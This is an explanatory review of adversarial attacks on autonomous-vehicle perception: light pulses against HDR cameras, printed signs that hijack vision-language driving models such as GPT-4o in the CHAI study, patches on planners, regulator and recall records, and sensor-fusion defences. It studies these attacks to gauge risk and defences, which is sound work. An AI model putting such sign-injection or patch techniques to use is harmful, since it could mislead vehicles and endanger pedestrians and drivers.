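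The bright lights scatter inside the lens and change the image's tones, mainly in the dark. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem. Cleaning up the glare and retraining a detector on similar scenes raised the average confidence by 0.20 for two of the detectors, so some of the information they had missed was still in the image.

Feldman and colleagues began this work because Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. They had no access to Tesla's detectors, and they caution that the causes of those crashes may differ from what they found. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla said that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty programme.

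### Pulses that upset high-dynamic-range cameras

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them to record both bright and dark areas, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Merging works well only if the light stays the same across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated that condition with pulsed light, which reached some exposures more than others.

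The light pulses made some cameras' images brighter but made a home security camera's image darker. About a third of that camera's frames counted as extremely dark compared with the same scene under steady or randomly flashing light. Compared with no added light, typical brightness fell only from 11.2 to 9.0 on the camera's scale. The camera switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with the pulses, but never under the steady or random light.

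HDR may not explain all of the darkening. One camera that did not merge exposures also severely darkened 27% to 30% of frames, though few reached the extreme level.

The team also tried the pulses on openpilot, in a parked car outdoors. With an object ahead, openpilot's screen normally showed a red, blocked path. Under the pulses it showed no path. The area of the image around a traffic cone went severely dark in 23% of frames, but the areas around a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter. Domeke and colleagues state that these tests do not show that detection, planning or control failed. They could not inspect openpilot's internal workings, so the missing path might mean that it no longer detected the object or only that it had stopped drawing a path.

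### Daylight, distance and a moving target

Daylight is the most common obstacle, because added light stands out less when the scene is already bright. Guo and colleagues give direct sunlight as over 100,000 lux, while Tsuruoka and colleagues give a road tunnel as about 54 lux, nearly 2,000 times less. In simulations of the pulsed light, the image went almost black at night, but by day its brightness changed by less than about 8% even in the most favourable position. The flicker worked under partly cloudy skies but weakened as the surroundings got brighter. Reflective patches also work at dusk, in tunnels and in dull weather. The laser worked both by day and at night.

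Light from most sources, such as a lamp, spreads out and weakens roughly with the square of the distance. When Domeke and colleagues moved their light source four times as far from a phone camera, the typical change in brightness shrank by about 80%. A laser beam loses much less intensity over distance because it stays narrow.

A sign is easier to aim at than a car because it stays still. The laser and the reflective patches need only a sign, whereas earlier attacks that shone light into a vehicle's camera had to follow the vehicle along the road. The flickering light also falls on a fixed sign, but its timing has to be adjusted as the car approaches. Guo and colleagues saw no clear change in its effect at speeds between 10 and 30 km/h. The pulsed light has to reach the camera, and the researchers tested it only on a parked car, with the source directly in front. In tests on separate cameras,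 the effect faded as they turned the light away from the lens.

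## Are driving models that read language easier to mislead?

Driving models that read language can take written words as instructions, so text that an ordinary sign reader would ignore can mislead them. In the most striking physical test, printed text caused a model to give a small robot car the wrong command about nine times in ten. Older types of patches also work on several newer models. But these studies did not try the same triggers on older systems, so they can't show which design is easier to mislead overall, and none of them tested a car on sale.

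### From pixels to a path

An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, with no separate module for signs or lanes, so developers can train the whole network for good driving instead of tuning each part for its own score. The drawback, as Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *AD²*, is that the network's parts exchange numbers with no plain meaning, so an engineer has no list of detected signs to inspect when the car does something odd.

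Many recent networks of this type select a path from a set of candidates. The planners tested in *Off the Rails* give each candidate path $v$ a score $\ell_v$, based on the camera images, and choose the one with the highest score:

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_v \ell_v.$$

An attacker can succeed by raising the score of a dangerous path slightly above that of the safe one, without hiding any pedestrian from the model. Some of the planners also score each path for collision risk, but a network calculates those scores from the same image features, so a patch can distort them too.

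A vision-language model takes pictures and text and produces text. In a driving system, it might describe the street, pick out what matters and recommend an action. A vision-language-action model, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, also turns its output into movement. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Alpamayo has a reasoning stage followed by a decoder that outputs steering and acceleration for the next few moments.

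### Which cars have them

The Chinese car maker XPeng has put a vision-language-action model into production cars. In August 2026 it said the second generation of the model could serve both cars with driver assistance and robotaxis, according to 孙's *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). The company also said Guangzhou had cleared its robotaxi for road tests with nobody in the driver's seat. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout to 22 September. XPeng has been testing the model in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July and plans its first global deliveries for the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026).

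Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA announced in October 2026 that they would extend their partnership, which includes Alpamayo and has driverless limousines among its goals. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) describes this as work on next-generation systems, so it isn't evidence that Alpamayo already drives customers' cars.

The model in a car may also differ from the one in a laboratory. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) notes that a reasoning model has to fit the car's computer and respond in time. XPeng offers a "Lite" version made by distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

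### Words as labels and words as orders

Text in a scene can mislead a model, which may identify an object by the word written on it instead of by its appearance. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) reports that misleading words pasted onto pictures cut the models' classification performance by up to 33%. It seems fair to call this error a learned shortcut, because words on objects usually describe them, so a model that relies on the text is usually right.

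Text can also act as an order, and the term "shortcut" fits this case less well. Road signs are orders, and a car should also follow a temporary sign that a road worker holds up. A model that follows a stranger's sign has read and understood it correctly, but has mistakenly treated it as having authority.

Ordinary software can keep its owner's commands apart from outside data. A camera image has no such separation, because genuine warnings, advertisements and malicious signs all reach the model as pixels. The car can't safely ignore all text, because it would miss real warnings, but following all text would let anyone with a printer mislead it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*

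By 2024, researchers had applied misleading text to driving models in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*. The best-known work on the subject came a year later.

### CHAI: signs that changed the command

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether text in a scene could take over the decisions of a driving system, a landing drone and a drone that tracks vehicles. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. The tests were black-box, but the researchers knew the standing instructions each system gave its model.

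For the driving task, the researchers used DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about a street scene before choosing an action. They digitally added signs to real photographs of street scenes where a wrong command could lead to a collision. They took the right command to be the system's most common answer in eleven runs on each unaltered photograph. An attack succeeded if the model gave the command the researchers wanted after the sign was added.

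The researchers also printed signs and tested them indoors on a small robot car with a second robot blocking its way, so the right command was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's command. The results for street photographs come from images the researchers had not used to develop the signs, and the two figures for the robot car come from two arrangements of the scene.

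| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Street photographs | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Indoor robot car | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% |
| Indoor robot car | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

The GPT-4o results are strong evidence that a sign can mislead the model. The InternVL results on street photographs are much weaker evidence than the 51% success rate suggests, because the model gave the attacker's command a third of the time with no sign present. The sign raised that rate by about 18 percentage points, and the results varied by around 15 points either way.

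Burbano and colleagues suggest that the attacks carried over to new photographs better with GPT-4o because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's reading could make this problem worse. The attacks also worked in Chinese and Spanish, which suggests that the model responded to the words' meaning rather than an odd pattern in the letters.

The model's explanations are the most worrying part because they show that it could recognise a danger and still follow the sign. In one robot test, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision with the robot in front, but recommended it anyway because it took the sign to mean that this was safe. In a street scene, it recognised the people crossing but recommended a turn that would have endangered them. In another example, the model followed the added text over a real stop sign. The paper also shows two signs that failed, where the model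 correctly stopped for pedestrians.

The drone tests suggest that the weakness is not limited to cars. In a flight simulator, a sign diverted the landing drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs. The tracking drone made a labeling error. With GPT-4o, text on the wrong car led the system to accept that car as its target in about nine out of ten images.

The university's account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), calls the project the first academic exploration of such attacks on AI systems that control physical machines. In it, Burbano says the threat "could be" real. Results from a small robot in a corridor can't support a much stronger claim, because the robot moved slowly in a simple scene and its model had no special training for driving.

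### Reading text without acting on it

Other models have the opposite problem of ignoring text they can read. Chang and colleagues tested seven vision-language models, all from 2025 or earlier, mainly on image editing and household robot tasks but also on driving. Most of the models could read text in a picture more than 80% of the time, but they often ignored it when they planned what to do.

In one comparison, GPT-4o followed helpful text in 65% of cases and misleading text in 8%, while GPT-5 followed helpful text in 3.7% and misleading text in none. A car that responded to text as GPT-5 did would be hard to mislead with a sign, but it might also ignore a handwritten warning that the bridge ahead is out. Across the models, better perception tended to increase the response to both kinds of text.

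Differences in set-up probably account for much of the gap between GPT-4o's 8% and the 82% in CHAI. Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that worked and asked the model an open question about what the vehicle should do. Chang and colleagues gave the model an explicit user instruction, which the text in the picture contradicted. A driving system is somewhere in between, since it has a destination and a set of rules but nobody telling it what to do at each crossing.

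Chang and colleagues also tried a remedy in which one model lists the text in the scene, another judges whether to trust it, and a third then makes the plan. With GPT-4o, this cut the share of misleading text followed to 0.7% and raised the share of helpful text followed to 99%. It worked less well with the weakest model, DeepSeek-VL, which followed only 38% of the helpful text. The extra steps also take time, which matters in a moving car.

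### Do the older patches still work?

A patch with no readable words can also mislead a language-based model. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on three open driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. One scenario had a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other had a concrete barrier beside a highway. The models gave the unsafe advice the researchers wanted in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch.

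The errors lasted for six to eight consecutive sampled frames, taken half a second apart, so a system that waited for a few frames to agree would not have caught them. The exact duration is doubtful, though, because the researchers report eight to twelve frames per approach, and only about seven or eight would fit at the stated speeds and viewing distances.

The model often stopped mentioning the danger. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and 21.2% with it. LeapVAD, which has a module for picking out critical objects, did better at 48.2%, but it still gave unsafe advice in 68.4% of frames at the crossing. If those two percentages cover the same frames, they overlap by at least 16.6%, meaning that LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in those frames and still gave unsafe advice, much as GPT-4o did with the robot.

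Other studies report similar results in less detail. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that surface textures designed for physical use caused several models to give wrong driving commands. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that digitally altered images lowered the scores of two driving models and four general ones by 19.6% on average.

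End-to-end planners without language vary more. *Off the Rails* tested four of them on many recorded drives, using simulated patches designed with full knowledge of each network. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
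| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

Random patches had little effect, so the designed patches did more than block the view. The designed patches made DiffusionDrive collide about ten times as often but barely changed the collision rate of GTRS-DP, which already collided in 9.3% of scenarios without an attack. Changing the camera's pixels directly was far more effective than any patch, with collision rates of 26% to 51%, but it requires access to the car's camera feed.

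These planners have no later step that checks the chosen path for safety, though a production system might well have one. The test also replayed recorded traffic, so it doesn't show whether the car or the drivers around it would have recovered.

Sahu and colleagues did let errors build up as the simulated car drove. Two end-to-end systems lost up to 99% of their driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other offences. However, the researchers interfered with the camera images rather than placing an object in the scene, and they tested only one route of about 1.1 kilometres.

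### Does context help?

There are good reasons to expect a model with broad knowledge of the world to be harder to fool. A language model has the knowledge to reject the kind of absurd speed limit that McAfee's Tesla accepted. It could also work out that a stop sign on an advertisement doesn't apply to traffic. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such models are promising in unexpected situations, and *Lost in Fog* (2026) cites a 12% improvement in planning in difficult scenarios for one version of Alpamayo.

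That improvement applies to difficult driving, not to scenes arranged to deceive the car. In the tests with deliberate triggers, the models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. GPT-4o, for example, identified the risk that the robot might crash. The remedy that Chang and colleagues tried suggests that context can help a good deal when a separate step checks whether the text is trustworthy. It seems unwise to rely on a model to make that check unprompted.

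Errors in a model's written reasoning may also affect how the car drives. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), researchers inserted text into Alpamayo's reasoning. Text about braking shortened the planned path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. Where the visual evidence was weak, the inserted text could cause a crash. To have this effect, a sign on the road would first have to change the model's reasoning, which the experiment did not test. The researchers treat the size of the effect as an upper bound because the simulator's images were unlike the real-world footage Alpamayo was trained on.

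Results on open research models do not show that deployed cars fail. A production model is trained on different data, and its maker may combine it with maps, other sensors and fixed rules. Burbano and colleagues left the effect of training against such attacks to future work, and Fernandez and colleagues say their patches still need a physical test on a closed course. The *VLADriveBench* researchers want the companies that build these models to run the benchmark on images like those used to train them.

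## Have such triggers caused trouble on public roads?

Ordinary objects and conditions have confused cars on public roads many times, and people have deliberately stopped driverless cars by crude methods. But the US investigation and recall files on Tesla, Waymo and Zoox contain no confirmed use of a crafted adversarial pattern outside research, and neither do news reports or AI Incident Database entries about cars misled by odd objects. Nobody compiled those records to find attacks, so the lack of a case is weak evidence that none has happened.

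### Tesla's driver assistance

NHTSA usually starts an investigation with a preliminary evaluation. It can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. Three of its Tesla investigations involve perception, and all three concern driver assistance.

The oldest case was about "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes complaints that 2021 and 2022 Teslas lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing in the lane ahead. Many drivers said this happened on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the road. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents but no collisions, and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without a recall.

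The shadows and some of Tesla's data suggest a perception error. Those data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But NHTSA did not establish a cause. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. Complaints also rose with publicity, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked unnecessarily.

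Needless braking can do harm in other circumstances. NHTSA also investigated the driverless vehicle maker Zoox after sudden braking led to rear-end collisions. It counted four crashes, three of them with injuries, in a fleet of 258 vehicles, and the investigation ended in a recall.

The second Tesla investigation centers on perception in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

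NHTSA upgraded this case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July the agency was still demanding test results. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also asks for material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The request concerns glare, fog and dust, which hide the scene from the camera, so the crashes needn't involve a learned shortcut.

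NHTSA opened the third investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), in October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million cars. According to Carrier Management (2025), the agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and crashed.

A car that runs a red light may have missed the light, or detected it and failed to stop. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA seeks to assess both whether FSD accurately detects signals, signs and lane markings and whether it responds to them appropriately. The investigation was still open in March 2026, and NHTSA had not named perception as the cause.

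### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo's recall reports are more informative about causes, though they give the company's own account. Two of them resulted from collisions with fixed objects. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles or appeared to disobey traffic signals and signs.

That same month, an empty Waymo hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) attributes such collisions to the combination of a low "damage score" that the perception system gave the pole and a map that lacked a hard road edge in front of it. The score presumably reflects how much harm hitting the pole would do. Perception was therefore part of the cause, but the car had evidently detected something there.

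The collisions with gates and chains are harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries, and attributes them to how the cars either detected the barriers or responded to them. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing both recalls.

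An outsider could easily misjudge the cause of the school-bus recall. Waymo cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights, as if they had failed to recognise them. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, but some then drove on because their software wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way. The error followed an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

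The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes one in the preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The remote worker made the decisive mistake, although the car's query suggests that its software could not confidently identify what it had detected.

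On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

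Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the clearest official record of robotaxis missing real signs. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned roadworks on a freeway, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had new software.

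Other recalls involved faults outside perception. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected a flooded stretch of road and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* covers a car that hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The odd scene acted as an accidental trigger, causing the car to mispredict where the pickup would go.

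### Accidental triggers known from videos

Several of the best-known stories about Teslas misreading their surroundings are based on drivers' videos, not regulators' findings. According to Gizmodo Australia, the story of a Tesla reading a Burger King sign as a stop sign began with a Model 3 owner's video, which Burger King then used in an advertisement. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) was cautious about accepting the campaign's claim.

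In July 2021 another owner posted a video in which the car repeatedly mistook a low moon for a traffic light, as Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, reproduces the owner's post, which said the car kept trying to slow down. The database also has an entry, *Report 1399*, about a Tesla that mistook red letters on a flag for a red light.

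A third owner filmed a dashboard display filling up with traffic lights while driving at over 80 mph behind a truck carrying switched-off ones, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*. Futurism's *Lunar Traffic Law* mentions a Tesla that mistook a stop sign printed on a billboard for a real one.

These videos are reasonable evidence that such mistakes happen. They don't show how often the same cars passed similar objects without trouble, or what the software was responding to. The mistakes involving the moon and the restaurant sign could have come from learned shortcuts, such as relying on colour and rough shape, but confirming that would require tests that vary those cues. The truck was different because it was carrying real traffic lights. The detector identified them correctly, but the car's software lacked the context needed to rule them out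 as signals that applied to the car.

In a less certain case, a driverless vehicle in Britain reportedly braked hard for life-size people in a film advertisement on a bus. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the account to John McDermid, a government adviser on autonomous vehicles. The headline names Waymo, but the story does not clearly establish whose vehicle it was. If the report is accurate, it suggests that lidar does not fully solve the problem of phantom pedestrians, because a distance sensor would detect the side of the bus behind the picture and confirm that something was there.

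### Crude interference

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. Months earlier, Cruise had told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for long periods because they are designed to be cautious when unsure of the safest path. Waymo also said its cars stop for safety reasons. The protesters therefore exploited a safety rule, and there is no sign that a learned shortcut was involved. Stopping causes problems too, since even before the protests the county transportation authority was hearing about driverless cars blocking lanes.

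In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, tried to stop Waymo cars by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes this as a success, but the summary is machine-written and the evidence is Carr's own footage. In the first video he stepped out from behind parked cars, so the Waymo may simply have stopped for a pedestrian. Carscoops reports that a car also stopped when he showed the shirt from the pavement, which is better evidence that the car responded to the printed sign. A proper test would have compared the shirt with a plain one over many passes.

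Some interference is closer to a complaint. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a San Francisco resident who put up an orange post with a handwritten notice banning Waymos at night, because up to seven an hour were reversing noisily out of a dead end. The motives in these cases were protest, attention and lost sleep, and nobody involved seems to have wanted a crash.

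### How a crafted attack could go unnoticed

Crash databases won't record a sticker's role in a crash unless someone looks for it. An investigator who finds that a car missed a stop sign would have to examine the sign, suspect a mark that people tend to overlook, and test it on the same software. If the driver brakes in time, there may be no crash to investigate.

The school-bus cases show how much the discovery of such failures depends on someone watching. The NTSB notes that the bus in Austin had cameras on its stop arms to record passing vehicles. The school district reported what they recorded. Road signs have no such cameras. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before the known one in Atlanta, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

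Crash data have gaps too. NHTSA believes that limits in how Tesla labelled its internal data could have led to under-reporting of FSD crashes. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's collection of data on autonomous vehicles.

A simple calculation shows how little an absence of reports may mean. If each attack has a probability $d$ of being recognised and reported, independently of the others, the probability that $k$ attacks produce no report is

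$$(1-d)^k.$$

If $d$ is 1%, 50 attacks would still produce no report about 61% of the time. If $d$ is 50%, five attacks would all go unreported only about 3% of the time. Nobody knows the value of $d$, but it is surely higher for a string of serious crashes at one junction than for a few wrong numbers on dashboards. The record is therefore evidence against frequent attacks with conspicuous results, but only weak evidence against rare or minor ones.

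### Would anyone bother?

The documented harm on public roads has come from things like glare, not from attackers. There is a good argument for giving deliberate attacks low priority, because someone who wants to cause a crash has easier ways to do it. Removing a stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, whatever they drive, and takes no knowledge of neural networks. Crafted patterns meant to hide a sign from a car's software are unreliable by comparison, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried them on production cars.

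The best reply is that one mark can affect every car running the same software. Different drivers tend to make different mistakes, although in the Austin bus case several made the same one within minutes. Cars with identical software are more likely to repeat an error exactly. The Waymo recall over roadworks is evidence of this, since seven cars made much the same mistake in one day with no attacker involved.

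Shared software matters more as fleets grow. If $n$ cars with the vulnerable software pass a mark, the mark fools each with probability $q$, and an error leads to a crash with probability $c$, then the expected number of crashes is $nqc$. Today such cars are a small share of traffic on most roads, and with driver assistance an alert driver keeps $c$ low. A missing stop sign affects far more vehicles, but drivers will notice and report it, while a subtle mark could stay in place for months. The argument that attackers have easier methods is therefore strongest for an attacker who wants one crash soon, and weaker for one who wants to disrupt a particular company's fleet.

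A flaw shared by a whole fleet can also be fixed with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers. Waymo sent its school-bus update to its whole fleet in 12 days, and NHTSA is now checking whether it works. Some cars never get an update. Tesla, for example, said it would not fix the generation of hardware that misread McAfee's altered speed limit sign.

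## Do extra sensors and cross-checks stop these attacks?

Extra sensors make it harder to hide or fake a solid object, but they add little protection when an attack changes what a sign says or where a lane line seems to run. Even with solid objects, researchers have found shapes that a camera and a lidar both miss, and fusion software that camera data can mislead even when the lidar data are intact. Software checks have reduced the effect of attacks, sometimes greatly, but researchers have tested few of them against an attacker who knows how they work.

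### Errors that have to coincide

Cameras, lidar and radar rely on different physics, so something that disrupts one often doesn't affect the others. Glare can blind a camera without affecting a radar, and a sticker changes an object's colour but hardly its shape. If one correct detection is enough to make the car brake, a hiding attack has to defeat every sensor at once.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera misses 1% of obstacles and the lidar misses 2%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle 0.01 × 0.02 of the time, or once in 5,000. Now suppose one obstacle in 200 is hard for both sensors, and each sensor has a 50% chance of missing it. The overall miss rates can stay at 1% and 2%, but the sensors now miss about one obstacle in 720 together.

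In general, if $p_C$ and $p_L$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between misses, the probability that both sensors miss is

$$P(\text{both}) = p_C\,p_L + \rho\sqrt{p_C(1-p_C)\,p_L(1-p_L)}.$$

In the example, $\rho$ is only about 0.08, yet joint misses are seven times as common as they would be with independent sensors. An attacker tries to build the rare object that is hard for both sensors to detect, so miss rates from ordinary driving don't reliably predict how well fusion will work against an attack.

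A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle rarely misses one, but it also brakes for false alarms from both sensors. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false alarms, but in the example it raises the miss rate to about 3%. A simple rule for combining sensors that protects against hiding attacks therefore makes appearing attacks easier, and vice versa.

### Signs and paint still depend on the camera

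Radar and lidar may detect a signboard but can't normally read it. Lidar can detect some road paint by how strongly it reflects, but not whether the paint is a valid lane line. For most of the sign and lane attacks in the research, a useful cross-check has to come from a map, earlier observations or the rest of the scene.

Memory is the weakest of these because it holds only what the car's own camera read earlier, including any mistakes. A map comes from a separate source, but it goes out of date. Suppose 2% of speed limits have changed since the last map update and the camera misreads 0.1% of signs. When the two disagree, the camera is wrong only about 5% of the time, so a car that always used the map's speed limit in those cases would usually be wrong.

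The car could instead adopt the lower of the limit on its stored map and the limit its camera reads. That would have stopped McAfee's Tesla from accelerating towards 85 mph, but it would not stop a car from obeying the false 5 km/h signs that Ma and colleagues tested. Stored maps are least useful for temporary signs, such as those for the ramp closures that Waymo's cars missed in Phoenix, unless someone reports the roadworks in time.

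Context checks compare a detection with other information the car has, such as which side of the road it should be on. The Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane apparently had no such check. The check requires no extra sensor, but it must allow exceptions because roadworks sometimes send traffic onto the other side, and each exception weakens it.

### Objects that the camera and lidar both miss

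Many researchers had treated fusion as a general defence because they assumed nobody could deceive all the sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by altering the shape of everyday objects, including a traffic cone. Shape affects both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections, so a single altered object could cause errors in both.

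The researchers attacked the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo and of Autoware, another open-source driving system, with full knowledge of how it worked. They inserted the objects digitally into 100 recorded driving scenes, and the software missed them more than 91% of the time. Objects made for one fusion algorithm also fooled others about 75% of the time on average, which suggests the networks share some weakness. Three further tests used real sensors or a complete simulated car.

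| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar on a real vehicle | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Lidar and phone camera on a miniature road | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
| Apollo in a driving simulator | No collisions in 100 runs | Collisions in all 100 runs |

In the simulator, the camera and lidar networks both missed the altered cone in every frame, so the fusion step had no detections of it to combine, and a better fusion method would not have helped.

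The road test, however, covered only the lidar because the team lost access to its vehicle, and nobody has driven a real autonomous vehicle at one of these objects. Cao and colleagues tested only rule-based fusion, which combines each sensor's finished detections. They think radar might make the attack harder, but radar also responds to shape, and the software that interprets its signals is often a neural network too. They don't count on automatic emergency braking as a backup either, citing a study in which the systems on popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

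### When one sensor misleads the rest

Many newer research models combine sensor data earlier, merging the internal features computed from the camera and the lidar before deciding what objects are there. This tends to improve accuracy on ordinary roads, but it also lets an error in one sensor corrupt the merged result.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar models through the camera alone. A patch on an object lowered the models' average confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156, a fall of 79%. For a model without lidar, the fall was 90%. The lidar therefore offered some protection, though much less than one might expect given that its data was intact.

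A patch elsewhere in the scene barely affected the camera-only model or four of the fusion models, but the other two fusion models lost 38% and 57% of their mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy. Those two were more vulnerable to this attack than the camera-only model.

The researchers also photographed people crossing a closed road, with and without a printed patch, and substituted these photographs for the camera images in recorded driving data. With the patch, average detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The test used real photographs of the patch, but it only approximated a car with both sensors because the lidar data came from the original recording, which had pedestrians in similar positions.

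Radar can help even less. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) interfered with one sensor at a time in five research models. The table shows how the error or accuracy of four models changed under strong simulated motion blur and, separately, after losing 70% of the radar points. The fifth model showed the same pattern.

| Model | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar points lost |
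|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection accuracy | −25% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection accuracy | −25% | −3% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +412% | +3% |
| DORN | Depth error | +333% | +2% |

The radar effects are small partly because the models make little use of the radar, so they are less reassuring than they seem. The detection models usually propose objects from the camera images and keep only the radar readings that match a proposal. Radar therefore can't help detect an object that was never proposed, however clear the echo. The table also doesn't measure exactly how much more the camera matters, because the blur and the missing points aren't equally severe.

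The fall in detection accuracy levelled off at about 25% even as the blur got stronger. One likely reason is that the researchers altered only the front camera's images, while the dataset also includes images from cameras facing other directions. The disturbances were also simulated, and none used stickers or other crafted patterns.

Designers can keep the sensors more independent. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tested five camera-lidar detectors on ten kinds of ordinary data fault and found that processing each sensor separately helped, while merging their features early and deeply hurt. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses the camera, the lidar or both for each object, depending on which seems reliable. It notes that many earlier methods deal mainly with predefined faults. A crafted trigger may not resemble any of those faults.

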